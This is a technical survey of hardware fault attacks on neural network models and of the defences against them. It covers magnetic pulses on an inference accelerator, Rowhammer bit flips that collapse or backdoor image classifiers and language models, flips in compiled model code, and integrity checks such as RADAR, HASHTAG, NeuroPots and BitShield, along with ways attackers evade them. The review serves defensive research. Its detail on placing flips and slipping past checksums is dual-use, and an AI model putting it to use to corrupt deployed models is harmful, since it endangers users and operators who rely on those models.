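The researchers recorded all 1,000 scores for every picture in 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, some scores reached the largest value the device can represent, and the network gave the same answer to every picture. These large scores resemble the jump to 2,000 that Bhasin and colleagues saw. The repeated answer differed between collapses, although the pulse was the same. In the other 10, the scores looked normal in size, but the network gave only about 350 different answers instead of 640. It still agreed with the intact model on about 23% of the pictures, which is hard to reconcile with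 the reported accuracy of 2% to 3% for collapsed ResNet-50 models. Some collapses may have been less complete than would be expected from that reported accuracy.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer would need more control than either team had. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) changed an image classifier's answer to a class of their choice on a reprogrammable chip. They caused a single clock glitch in the classifier's final step, which picks the highest score. That attack requires precise timing, which the closed design of the Neural Compute Stick makes difficult.

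### Corruption of an idle model

The trials on the idle stick matter most for integrity checks because they show that a loaded model is vulnerable for as long as it stays in memory. Across the three networks, 190 of 768 pulses on the idle stick caused a collapse, compared with 188 of 768 on the working stick. A doorbell or a factory camera may load its model once and keep it in memory for months.

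A load-time check would have passed in all of these trials because the host had loaded an intact model. Before firing the pulse, the researchers confirmed this by having the stick classify a reference picture correctly. The damage from the pulse lasted through every later picture. Reloading the model restored normal accuracy in every case, so the pulse had neither altered a permanent copy nor destroyed any circuits.

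A run-time hash of the weights might not have been enough either. Kučerák and colleagues could not find out what the pulse had changed, but suggest it could have been the weights, the compiled instructions that the host sends with them, or settings such as scale factors and memory addresses that the stick prepares when it loads a model. A hash of the weights would cover only the first. The host also cannot compute one on this stick, because OpenVINO offers no way to read the weights back. It can only test the stick's behaviour, for example by running the reference picture again at intervals.

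### From laboratory rates to accidents and attacks

The researchers measured the collapse rate of one in four trials at a spot they had chosen because it produced many faults and few hangs. When they fired at 2,750 random positions above the idle stick, only three pulses caused a clear collapse, about one in 900. Nobody has measured how often disturbances of that strength occur around a stick in use, so neither rate shows how often accidental disturbances would corrupt one.

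An attacker's chances are just as uncertain. Breier and Hou report that injection devices often cost less than $1,000, and Kučerák and colleagues moved their coil with parts from a 3D printer, so equipment is not a great obstacle. But the attacker would need time with the opened device, and the sensitive spot may lie elsewhere on another unit. Kučerák and colleagues tested only one stick. Their results on it were stable, with two sessions of 64 trials on different days differing by at most one trial in each class. They did not run an equally long series without pulses, so they cannot fully rule out another cause for a few of the failures, but it would be strange if failures from another cause clustered at particular spots on the chip.

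Kučerák and colleagues present their work mainly as a reliability study that uses the magnetic pulse as a cheap substitute for radiation and electrical interference. They expect other brief disturbances to produce the same four classes of outcome, but in different proportions. *The Fault in Our Chips*, a survey of accelerator faults by Kundu, Das and colleagues, lists ageing and manufacturing defects as causes of permanent faults. Reloading the model fixed every collapse on the stick, but it would not repair a worn-out memory cell.

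Particle beam tests come closer to a real fault rate. A beam can deliver years' worth of natural radiation in a short time, and researchers can scale the number of faults down to natural levels because they know the dose. The radiation tests by Libano and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used a small digit recognizer. Its 1-bit version was 39% less sensitive, but according to Breier and colleagues, the share of its faults that led to a wrong classification was about 12% higher. If that 12% is a relative increase, the 1-bit network still made about a third fewer errors from radiation, since 0.61 × 1.12 is 0.68.

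Breier and colleagues think the 1-bit network did better partly because it has fewer bits for a particle to hit. Their pulse experiment did not measure this benefit, because every full piece occupied 4 megabytes regardless of format. An int8 model takes up a quarter of the memory of its 32-bit version, so it should receive about a quarter as many accidental flips in the same kind of memory.

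## Attacks by software on shared memory

Rowhammer needs no equipment near the device, so one malicious app could in principle attack many devices. It works on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which phones, laptops and servers use as main memory, but not on the static RAM inside microcontrollers.

### How opening one row of memory disturbs another

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The cells form rows, typically of 65,536 bits (8 kilobytes), and the memory has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Opening a row copies its contents into a buffer and drains the cells, so the memory then recharges them. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the processor's memory controller refreshes every row, usually every 64 milliseconds.

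Opening a row also disturbs the rows beside it, because electromagnetic interference makes their capacitors leak faster. One disturbance does no harm, since the next refresh restores the lost charge. But if a program opens the same row tens of thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the memory reads it as the opposite bit. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full charge, and the error stays until a program writes new data there. The attacking program only reads memory it is allowed to read, so the operating system has no forbidden access to block.

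The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. In the first large study, Kim and colleagues (2014) found bit flips in 110 of 129 DDR3 memory modules. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) reports that DDR3 chips could withstand about 139,000 openings of a row, while some newer chips failed after 45,000 with their built-in protection switched off. *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation via New Experimental Insights* (2024) describes a study of 1,580 chips, including phone memory, that found the same trend.

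Most cells never flip, however hard a program hammers the rows around them. Small variations in manufacturing leave a few cells with capacitors or transistors that lose charge unusually easily. Manufacturing also fixes where these weak cells are and the direction in which each one tends to flip. Two chips of the same model have weak cells in different places. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pattern is distinctive enough to identify an individual chip.

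Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements on 40 DDR4 memory modules. In the rows under attack, between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33. The person detector described earlier has about 2 million bits. At the median rate, hammering all the memory that holds it would flip about 66 of them, but any particular bit would have only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of flipping.

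Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), which detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. They advertised DDR4 memory with this protection as free of Rowhammer, but did not publish how it worked. Frigo and colleagues first tried the known attacks on 42 recent DDR4 modules and got no bit flips. After working out how TRR selected rows to refresh, they found access patterns it missed and caused flips in 13 of the 42. A later tool, Blacksmith, caused flips in all 40 modules tested.

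### What an attack on a model requires

Flipping an arbitrary bit in memory is much easier than damaging a chosen program. An attack on a model needs several conditions to hold at once.

The attacker must be able to run code on the device while the model is in DRAM. The memory must also have cells that flip despite its protection, and the attacker has to find them on that particular device. This requires knowing which addresses belong to neighbouring rows, but processors scatter addresses across the memory chips for speed, and processor makers seldom publish how they do so.

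A part of the model that is useful to the attacker must then be stored in a weak cell and hold the value that the cell can lose. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the model, though how much depends on the attack. Finally, the device has to keep using the damaged copy, since reloading the model from an intact file removes the error.

Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, measured how often today's tools can meet the hardware conditions for a Rowhammer attack. They gave volunteers a program, mostly on USB sticks, that ran seven published Rowhammer tools without expert help. It collected results from 822 computers between December 2024 and June 2025. The program worked out the address scheme on 371 of them (45%) and flipped bits on 93 (11%).

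The true share of computers that an attacker could exploit may be higher or lower than 11%. Many of the failures came from the tools, most of which work mainly on Intel processors, and Heckel and colleagues think better tools might raise the share to between 20% and 40%. But all the tools that worked well on DDR4 needed a memory setting that a program usually cannot obtain without administrator rights. The researchers also recruited many of the volunteers at conferences, so the sample was not random.

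Criminals do not seem to have adopted Rowhammer. Sims writes in the trade press article *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. The lack of reports is better evidence that criminals have not used Rowhammer to take over computers, which an investigator might trace, than that they have not flipped a few bits in a model, since those changes disappear at the next restart.

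### Tests on phones

Before 2016, researchers doubted that Rowhammer could work on phones because they suspected that ARM memory controllers were too slow. In *Drammer* (2016), van der Veen, Fratantonio and colleagues showed that it could. With full control of an LG Nexus 5, they caused up to 150 bit flips per minute. They then built an attack that any Android app could carry out without permissions or a software flaw.

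The researchers tested 27 devices and caused bit flips on 18. Of the 21 devices with 32-bit processors, 17 were vulnerable, compared with only one of the six with 64-bit processors. Most phones on the market at the time had 32-bit processors, which 64-bit processors have since replaced. Six devices are too few to show whether the 64-bit devices resisted better because of their memory, their controllers or chance.

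Van der Veen and colleagues gained full control of a phone by corrupting the tables in which the operating system records which memory each program may use. They did not attack a neural network, but an attacker with full control can overwrite any weight in a model directly, without searching for weak cells in the memory that holds it. Flipping bits in the model itself would make sense mainly for an attacker who cannot reach these tables or who wants to leave the rest of the phone untouched.

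Frigo and colleagues later tested 13 phones with LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X, low-power types of memory with built-in protection, and caused bit flips on five, so the protection had gaps. This result cannot be compared directly with the earlier 18 out of 27, because the two groups used different phones, memory and attack methods, and neither tested a representative sample of phones in use.

Newer phones use LPDDR5 or its successors. No published test appears to have tried Rowhammer on these phones, so their exposure is unmeasured. Heckel and colleagues list the memory types on which Rowhammer attacks have been demonstrated, and the newest phone memory on the list is LPDDR4X. *Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep* (2026) reports the address scheme of the LPDDR5 memory on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running neural networks outside data centres. The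 researchers know of no earlier systematic study of this kind on an embedded board with LPDDR5. An attacker needs the address scheme, but it does not show whether the memory has cells that Rowhammer can flip.

Desktop memory of the same generation is only a rough guide to phone memory. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found that the protection in DDR5 has far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, but they still got past it. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that the tests used 15 modules, all from SK hynix, on a computer with an AMD Zen 4 processor. Phones use different memory chips and controllers. The chips in a current phone may have weaker cells than those tested in 2020, better protection, or both, and only a test on the phone can show which matters more.

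### Attacks on networks in running computers

DeepHammer, the 2020 attack whose search skips bits the memory cannot flip, was an early demonstration of Rowhammer against a neural network on a real computer. According to Chen and colleagues, the experiment used DDR3 memory, the generation before manufacturers built TRR into the chips.

Like other bit searches, DeepHammer required the weights and test data. The attacker's program also had to be able to read the model file on the victim's computer. The operating system keeps one copy of a file in memory for all the programs that read it, so the attacker could damage the victim's weights without permission to write to the file. Denying the attacker's program read access to the file would have blocked this route. Later research has mostly tried to remove one or more of these requirements.

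#### A backdoor designed for one memory chip

Roy and colleagues addressed a different weakness of the earlier attacks: hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose. Backdoors are especially sensitive to these unintended flips, because one in an important weight can reduce the network's accuracy on normal inputs or disable the trigger. Earlier researchers had tried to reduce the number of flips a backdoor needs, from 84 in one design to one in a more recent design, but even one specified bit may be impossible to flip on a given chip.

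ROBBIN instead starts with a map of all the bits that flip on the target chip. A program then searches for a combination of these flips that forms a backdoor, treating the unwanted flips as part of the design and testing the damaged network's accuracy at each step. The researchers evaluated the method for three DDR4 chips, using two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, in both 32-bit floating point and int8. With the trigger present, the networks gave the attacker's answer almost 90% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%.

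The method requires full knowledge of the network, which Roy and colleagues consider realistic because many products use public models. It also requires time on the target machine to map its memory. The researchers assume a cloud or edge computer that runs the same model for a long time, so one map serves for many attacks. To plant backdoors on a thousand phones, an attacker would have to map each phone's memory, and the program would have to design a new backdoor for each one.

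#### Flips in the program code

Chen and colleagues attacked the code of compiled models instead of the weights. A neural network compiler, such as TVM or Glow, turns a network into machine code specific to its structure. The loops and address calculations in this code determine which numbers the processor multiplies and adds. If a bit flip makes a loop stop after its first pass, the network ignores most of its inputs, even though all its weights are correct. Gaine and colleagues achieved a similar effect on a microcontroller by using magnetic pulses to make it skip instructions. A skipped instruction affects only one run, but a flipped instruction stays in memory and affects every run until the program reloads its code.

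The researchers examined 16 compiled networks, including three quantized ones, and looked for single bits whose flipping would reduce a classifier to guessing without crashing it. For a network that generates images, they counted flips that drastically changed the output. Each program contained between 1,733 and 35,109 such bits, or 0.5% to 7.5% of its code. In the quantized networks, the share was 0.5% to 2.2%. Quantization did not always lower the number of vulnerable bits, however. The quantized version of ResNet-50 had 15,846, nearly twice as many as the 32-bit version trained on the same pictures, because its code was more than twice as long.

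Flipping many of these bits is harmful whatever the weights are, so an attacker can find them without seeing the victim's weights. Chen and colleagues trained networks of the same structure on random noise with random labels, compiled them, and looked for bits that ruined all of them when flipped. They trained the networks because training makes a network rely on some inputs more than others, which affects which faults matter. About 70% of the bits they found also ruined the victim's network when flipped, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random from the code.

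They then carried out the attack on DDR4 memory, where it took an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. The first flip was enough in 71% of cases, and three in 96%. The attacker had to know the network's structure and which compiler the victim had used, but did not need to read any of the victim's files.

This attack does not apply directly to TensorFlow Lite Micro, which interprets the model instead of compiling it. But the interpreter is also a program, so some danger remains. Abumandour and colleagues describe the FrameFlip attack, which corrupts a mathematics library that model-running software shares with other programs. A hash would have to cover the code as well as the weights to detect either attack. BitShield, a defence for compiled models, protects their code.

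#### An attack without the weights or the model file

Abumandour and colleagues tested their attack on a desktop computer running Linux 7.0, with an Intel Coffee Lake processor and protected memory. The victim's program loaded its networks with PyTorch, a widely used framework. The attacker's program had no special rights. It did not read the weights or open the model file, and it needed no test data.

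As in the simulations, the flips only had to land somewhere in the biases or other high-precision parameters. The researchers searched one gibibyte of the computer's memory for weak cells and selected 16 four-kilobyte blocks that contained some. They then arranged for the victim's program to store parts of its model in these blocks. The table shows the results for nine of the ten networks from the simulations.

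| Network | Task | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Accuracy of guessing | Average number of useful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | Small photographs | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | Small photographs | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | Small photographs | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | Detecting a person | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
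| Four language models | Exam questions | 56.5% to 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 64 to 67 |

The table shows medians, so up to half of the attacks on a network did less damage than the figure given. Few attacks crashed the victim's program, which would have revealed them. With 16 blocks, fewer than 3% of attacks on the image and speech networks caused a crash, and none of the attacks on the language models did.

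Small networks were harder to hit because their biases fill only a small part of a block. When the researchers used four blocks instead of 16, at least one flip reached the right parameters in 98.9% or more of attempts on ResNet18, ResNet50 and the language models, but in fewer than half of attempts on ResNet8 and DS-CNN. Covering every position where the biases might end up raised the rate for those two to at least 83%, so a network's small size slows this attack but does not prevent it.

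The attacker still needed to know the network's structure, which the researchers assume an attacker can learn by observing the victim's program or querying the model. The attacker also had to be able to run a copy of the victim's program in advance to learn how it uses memory. During the attack, the attacking program had to be active on the same processor core while the victim was loading its model. An attacker therefore has many more opportunities against a phone app that loads its model at each launch than against a camera that loads its model once and runs for months.

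#### From a desktop to a phone

Nobody has shown this attack on a phone, so applying the result to phones is an inference. Part of that inference is well supported, because LiteRT models for phones also store their biases as 32-bit integers, and a flipped bit in a bias does the same damage on any processor. Ordinary apps have also caused bit flips in phones with older memory.

It is uncertain whether an app could flip bits in another app's model. The desktop attack depended on how Linux allocates memory and on the order in which PyTorch loads a network. Android is built on Linux but manages apps differently, and an app that maps its model file into memory does not load the weights the way PyTorch does. An attacker would therefore need a new way to place the model on weak memory cells. There is a precedent in Drammer, where van der Veen and colleagues found that the established desktop techniques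 did not work on phones and then developed others that did.

### Which devices run untrusted programs beside a model

Phones and tablets are the most clearly exposed to these attacks, because they run apps from many developers in the same memory. An attacker may not need to install an app, since researchers have caused bit flips with JavaScript, which web pages can run. Televisions and car displays that accept apps from other companies are similarly exposed.

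Abumandour, Roy and their colleagues had in mind edge computers that several customers share. For example, a factory computer might run one supplier's camera software beside another supplier's maintenance program. Each supplier trusts its own software but has little control over the other's. The operator can limit the danger by keeping the programs' data physically apart in memory, so that hammering one program's rows cannot disturb another's. Abumandour and colleagues report that Citadel, a system that does this, uses 7.2% more memory on average, and they expect it to stop their attack.

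Many cameras, doorbells and industrial controllers have DRAM and run Linux but execute only the manufacturer's software, so a Rowhammer attacker first has to get a program onto the device, for example through a flaw in its network software. As a partial exception, Frigo and colleagues cite research in which network traffic alone caused bit flips, although the targets were servers. Once a program is on the device, Rowhammer is useful only if that program lacks permission to overwrite the model directly.

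On a microcontroller that runs a single program, a Rowhammer attacker has no separate program from which to launch the attack. Some boards add an external memory chip that uses DRAM cells internally, but an attacker would have to run code on the microcontroller to hammer it, and could then usually change the model directly. Physical attacks and altered model files are more realistic threats to these devices.

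An accelerator's exposure to Rowhammer depends on where it keeps the model. Weights and biases are protected once loaded if the accelerator holds them all in on-chip memory. Other accelerators repeatedly fetch parameters from main memory, where other programs on the host may be able to corrupt them. An accelerator with its own DRAM may also be vulnerable, since *GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer to the memory on graphics cards.

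## Tests of methods that detect corrupted models

Most of the attacks described so far change at least one of the stored bytes that the developer shipped. A device can detect the change with a checksum or hash, or look for damage indirectly by testing whether the model still gives sensible answers. Researchers have built both kinds of check, mostly to stop Rowhammer attacks on image classifiers.

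### The cost of a full hash

The most thorough check is a cryptographic hash of the whole model, which the device computes when it loads the model. The time it takes is

time = bytes × cycles per byte / clock rate

The person detector is 250,000 bytes. Assuming the hash takes 50 processor cycles per byte, an 80 MHz chip needs 12.5 million cycles, or about 0.16 seconds, to hash the model.

Published timings for a simpler calculation suggest that the assumption is reasonable. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, simulated a chip with ARM Cortex-M4F cores running at 1 GHz and timed a cyclic redundancy check, a common type of checksum. It added 17.9 milliseconds to each run of ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 bytes of weights, and 317 milliseconds to each run of ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million. These times equal 66 and 27 cycles per byte, so the person detector would need between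 0.08 and 0.21 seconds on the 80 MHz chip. This estimate is rough because a cryptographic hash takes more computation than a checksum. The simulated chip also had eight cores, and if they shared the work, a single core could take up to eight times as long, or about 1.7 seconds, which would still be tolerable for a doorbell that starts up a few times a year.

A full hash at load covers the biases as well as the weights, but it misses later faults, such as those that magnetic pulses caused in an idle accelerator. On a phone, the operating system may drop part of a memory-mapped model from memory and read it from storage again after the check. A well-timed glitch could also make the chip skip the instruction that compares the hash with the reference value.

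### The gap between repeated checks

A device can repeat the hash while the model is in use. Suppose the person detector classifies ten pictures a second and the device checks the model once a minute. If a fault occurs at a random moment, the next check is 30 seconds away on average, and the device gives about 300 answers in that time. In general:

average number of affected answers = answers per second × seconds between checks / 2

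The worst case is 600 answers, and an attacker who knows when the checks run can try to cause it by timing the fault just after a check. The effect depends on the product. A lock may open after one wrong answer, while a sensor that reports a daily average would hardly be affected.

At 0.16 seconds per check, one check a minute takes 0.26% of the processor's time. The device cannot run a full check before every picture, because it has only 0.1 seconds for each one. It could instead divide the model into slices, each with its own reference value, and check them in turn between pictures. If it spent 5% of its time on this, it would check the whole model every 3.1 seconds, and a fault would affect about 16 answers on average. The average delay would be twice as long with a single hash for the whole model, computed at the same pace, because a fault in a part the device has already read goes undetected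 until the next pass.

Rowhammer attacks are slow enough for periodic checks to be useful. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepHammer can reduce a network to random guessing within 66 seconds. A check once a minute would run about once during such an attack and detect any flips made by then. But periodic checks miss faults that leave the stored model intact, such as skipped instructions.

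### Cheaper checks on selected weights

RADAR, designed by Li and colleagues, checks the weights each time the processor fetches them from main memory, so it leaves no gap between the check and the use. To keep the overhead low, it concentrates on sign bits, because the progressive bit search, the standard method for choosing which bits to flip, mostly selects those. In 100 simulated attacks of ten flips each, the search selected the sign bit for all 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and for 913 of 1,000 in ResNet-18.

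It divides the weights of a layer into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and stores only two bits of the result:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. For example, a group with the weights 5, −3, 12 and 40 has a sum of 54, so both bits are 0. Flipping the sign bit of 5 turns it into −123 and the sum into −74, so both bits become 1. Flipping the sign bits of 5 and 12 lowers the sum by 256, which changes S_A. But flipping the sign bits of 5 and −3 lowers one weight by 128 and raises the other by 128, so the sum is still 54 and the check does not detect the change.

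RADAR makes it harder to choose such pairs. It builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory, and a secret key determines which weights it adds and which it subtracts. An attacker without the key cannot tell whether two flips in a group will cancel. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who made ten further flips in the opposite direction to hide the first ten. This greatly reduced the detection rate when the groups were not scattered, but with scattered groups the rate was about the same as for the ordinary attack.

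Against the ordinary attack, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips in ResNet-18. One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so few complete attacks would go undetected. On the simulated chip, RADAR slowed ResNet-18 by 1.8% and ResNet-20 by 5.3%, compared with 9.7% and 27% for the cyclic redundancy check. Its stored bits took up 5.6 kilobytes for ResNet-18, with weights in groups of 512, and 8.2 kilobytes for the much smaller ResNet-20, with weights in groups of eight.

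Flips below the sign bit often go undetected. Flipping the second-highest bit changes the sum by 64, which alters the stored bits only about half the time. This would account for most of the missed flips in ResNet-18, where 87 of the 1,000 flips were below the sign bit. An attacker can exploit this weakness by targeting the second-highest bit, but on ResNet-20 the attack needed about 30 such flips to do the same damage as ten in the sign bit. The researchers could detect these flips by storing a third bit per group.

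RADAR is much weaker against accidental faults, which are equally likely to hit any bit of a weight. Flipping bit j changes the sum by 2^j and has about a 2^j/128 chance of altering S_B. This chance averages 25% over the eight bits, so about three-quarters of single accidental flips would go undetected. The undetected flips tend to be the least harmful, but a manufacturer that wants early warning of failing memory needs a proper checksum.

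Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, took a different approach: they hash whole layers, but only those that an attacker is most likely to target. The method uses the Pearson hash, which reduces any number of bytes to one. It needs a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. For each byte x of the layer, the program combines x with the current hash h by exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that can be undone, and looks up the result in the table:

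new h = T[h ⊕ x]

Because every step is reversible, one changed weight leaves a different value at that step and at every later one, so the final hash always changes. If two or more weights in a layer change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with a probability of 1 in 256. An attack that changes several weights in each of k hashed layers therefore escapes with a probability of (1/256)^k. (The paper calls this number a lower bound on detection, but it is the chance of a miss.)

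To choose which layers to hash, the program estimates how much the network's error would grow if a weight changed sign. The estimate is the square of the weight multiplied by its gradient, and a layer's score is the average of its five highest values. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive bit search 50 times on each of six int8 networks. Hashing one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG-11 and AlexNet. ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 needed two layers, and ResNet-34 needed three. MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, needed five, though hashing three detected 96.2% of attacks. The method raised no false alarms on intact models, whereas Javaheripi and Koushanfar cite false-alarm rates of 4% to 12% for an earlier defence that used a trained classifier to recognize altered weights.

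HASHTAG also needs little memory and time. Each hashed layer needs one byte plus a 256-byte table, which layers can share. The researchers simulated the bit flips but timed the hashing on a Jetson TX2, another of Nvidia's small computers for neural networks. The hashing took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time the board's graphics processor needed to run the network. Their report that HASHTAG is about 180 times faster than RADAR is misleading, because it measures each check relative to the time the whole network takes, and ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds on their board's main processor compared with 3.3 seconds in RADAR's simulation. RADAR also checks every layer.

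An attacker can escape HASHTAG by changing only the layers it does not hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but they tested a standard search that does not try to avoid them. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 three times, with a different batch of images and 20 flips each time, and no layer received a flip in all three attacks. HASHTAG's result for this network is still possible, since an attack has to hit only one of the two hashed layers to be detected, but it depends on which images the attacker chooses.

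Liu and colleagues' NeuroPots defence tries to steer the flips towards decoys, which they call honey neurons. The bit search favours weights with large gradients, and a weight's gradient is proportional to the output of the neuron that feeds it. The researchers therefore alter a few neurons to increase their outputs, typically to twice the original size. The search is then more likely to choose the weights leading out of those neurons, so the device has to verify only those weights, with a checksum.

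In six int8 networks, the decoys made up less than 1% of the neurons, except in ResNet-20, where they made up 2.8%. Liu and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack, with 50 sets of flips for each. In four of the seven, the attacker knew about the decoys but not where they were, and tried to evade them, for example by avoiding the most attractive weights. Every attack hit at least one decoy, so the defence detected them all. In three example attacks on VGG-16, the decoys received 10 of 13 flips, 6 of 6 and 6 of 10. When the researchers monitored randomly chosen neurons instead, they had to cover half of ResNet-20 to detect 90% of attacks, and the network took 2.6 times as long to run.

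Checking for and repairing damaged decoys added 1.1% to 9.7% to the running time and 0.1% to 1.3% to the storage. Altering the neurons lowered the networks' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. ResNet-20 ran in 1.13 milliseconds without the defence, compared with 59 milliseconds on the graphics processor of HASHTAG's test board, so the absolute times are a poor guide to speed on small devices. An attacker who knows exactly which neurons are decoys can bypass them all. Liu and colleagues propose making the most sensitive of the other neurons less sensitive, so that this attacker needs many more bit flips.

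RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots all assume an attacker who uses gradients to choose which bits to flip. Abumandour and colleagues argue that their attack avoids all three because it flips any bit it can reach in the biases and other high-precision parameters. They did not test the attack against these defences, but the argument is strong for RADAR, which adds up only int8 weights, and for NeuroPots, which checks only the weights leading out of its decoys. HASHTAG would detect a changed bias only if the bias belonged to a hashed layer and the hash included it. Biases are a small part of the model, so a developer could add them to any of these checks with little overhead.

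### Checks on code as well as weights

Bit flips can also damage the program that runs the model. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, reversed the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a mathematics library, one at a time while running ResNet-50. Only 85 of the changes reduced accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or hang. Harmful bits are therefore rare in such a library, but an attacker who knows where they are needs to flip only one. At the time, Yan and colleagues knew of no defence for mathematics libraries and only one for the code of compiled models.

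That defence is BitShield, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, the same six researchers who attacked compiled models with Rowhammer. *BITSHIELD* first shows why an ordinary checksum is not enough. In its example, one flipped bit turns a harmless instruction into two others that exit the current function early, so a checksum comparison later in that function never runs.

BitShield therefore uses two checks. Before running each layer, the program computes a checksum of its own code, compares it with a stored value and stops if they differ. The second check measures how far the output probabilities are from equal probabilities for every class. It computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the gradient's absolute values to get one number per input. The developer records the minimum, average and maximum of this number over the training data, then extends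 the range at each end by 30% of that end's distance from the average. If the three values were 2, 5 and 12, the accepted range would be 1.1 to 14.1. Any input with a number outside the range triggers an alarm.

To protect the second check from tampering, the compiler scrambles some of the numbers the check needs, using the correct code checksum as the key. The running program unscrambles them with the checksum it has just computed. If the code has changed, the unscrambled numbers are wrong and the result almost certainly falls outside the range. An attacker cannot disable this protection by skipping one comparison, because the scrambling steps are spread throughout the calculation.

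Chen and colleagues tested BitShield against attackers who knew the model, the defence and the weak cells in the simulated memory. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points without triggering an alarm or a crash. Without BitShield, 98.75% of attacks succeeded. With it, no attacks on code succeeded, and 7.5% of attacks on weights did. When the attacker avoided up to 90% of the bits that most affect the second check, the success rate against weights rose to about 15%. Successful attacks on weights also did less harm, leaving average accuracy at 54% instead of 11%.

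The researchers summarize these results as a mitigation rate of 97.5%. This differs from a detection rate because in 2,346 of the 5,000 attacks on code, the attacker found no usable bit in the simulated memory and so flipped none. BitShield's checks stopped 2,511 attacks, and the other 143 did too little damage to count. The checks detected 2,225 of the 2,500 attacks on weights, or 89%.

BitShield slowed the models by 2.5% on average and by at most 8.2%. It raised no false alarms on ordinary test images and flagged up to 1.3% of images from unrelated collections. But the tests used floating-point models on a 32-core server, with simulated bit flips. Yan and colleagues consider the method ineffective for quantized models because it needs gradients that such models cannot compute. If they are right, BitShield in its present form could not protect most models on small devices.

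### Checks on the answers

The remaining methods test the model's behaviour. The simplest runs the model on a reference input, a stored picture whose correct output is known. Kučerák and colleagues used one to confirm that the Neural Compute Stick 2 had loaded its model correctly, and they recommend such tests for products. A device that classifies ten pictures a second and tests one reference picture a minute would spend less than 0.2% of its time on the test.

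The test detects severe damage more reliably than slight damage. If the damaged model still answers a fraction a of all pictures correctly, and the reference pictures are typical, the chance that n of them all pass is a^n. If accuracy falls to 5%, a single picture detects the damage 95% of the time. If the fault changes only one answer in ten, the device needs 29 pictures to have the same chance of detecting it. Comparing all the output scores with stored ones is much more sensitive than comparing answers, although the device must allow for harmless rounding differences.

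A model with few classes needs at least one reference picture for each class, because a person detector stuck on "person" would pass every test that uses a picture of a person. No practical number of reference pictures will reveal a backdoor that responds only to the attacker's trigger.

Kučerák and colleagues also recommend repeated inference, in which the device runs the model twice on the same input and compares the answers, or runs it three times and takes the majority. This detects a skipped instruction, unless the attacker repeats the fault at the same point in each run. It does not detect a flipped bit in stored weights, because every run uses the same wrong weights. It also at least doubles the time and energy needed for each answer.

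DeepDyve avoids part of that overhead by training a smaller network to imitate the main model. It runs both on every input, and if they disagree, it runs the main model again and accepts the new answer. Yan and colleagues report 9.1% extra computation for small colour photographs. The rerun helps only if the fault has disappeared by then, as it does after a skipped instruction.

Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve in 2026 against bit flips that stay in memory. Their checker was half the size of the main model. Before the attack, it wrongly flagged 9% of inputs. The researchers' consistency measure, presumably the share of inputs on which the two models agree, was 84%. They then flipped 20 bits in each model's high-precision parameters, reasoning that an attacker who can find one model's biases in memory can also find the other's. DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, and consistency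 fell to 1%. But it could not restore the correct answers, because rerunning the main model produced the same wrong answer.

The checker worked well as an alarm. A device that counted disagreements would have detected the jump from 9% to 96% within seconds. For example, it could raise an alarm when the models disagree on at least 10 of 20 pictures. If the pictures are independent, the normal rate of 9% would trigger a false alarm in about three of every million sets of 20, while a rate of 96% would almost always trigger a real one. Successive camera pictures are often nearly identical, so a real device would have to count over a longer period. It would also need an intact copy of the model to reload.

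Northeastern University's *HammerDodger* likewise monitors the model's integrity through its outputs, using the raw scores without a second network. It also keeps rearranging the model's channels so that the bits the attacker chose change position. Abumandour and colleagues expect this to have little effect on their attack, which does not depend on exact positions.

### Coverage and cost compared

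In the table, "file edit" means a change to the stored model before the device loads it, and "memory flip" means a change after loading. The entries assume that the attacker cannot alter the check or its reference value. Most of the tests covered only memory flips, so the entries for file edits and skipped instructions are inferred from how each method works.

| Method | File edit | Memory flip | Skipped instruction | Cost | How researchers tested it |
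|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hash at load | Yes | No | No | About 0.16 s per start | Calculated example |
| Full hash, repeated | Yes | Yes, after a delay | No | About 0.16 s per check | Calculated example |
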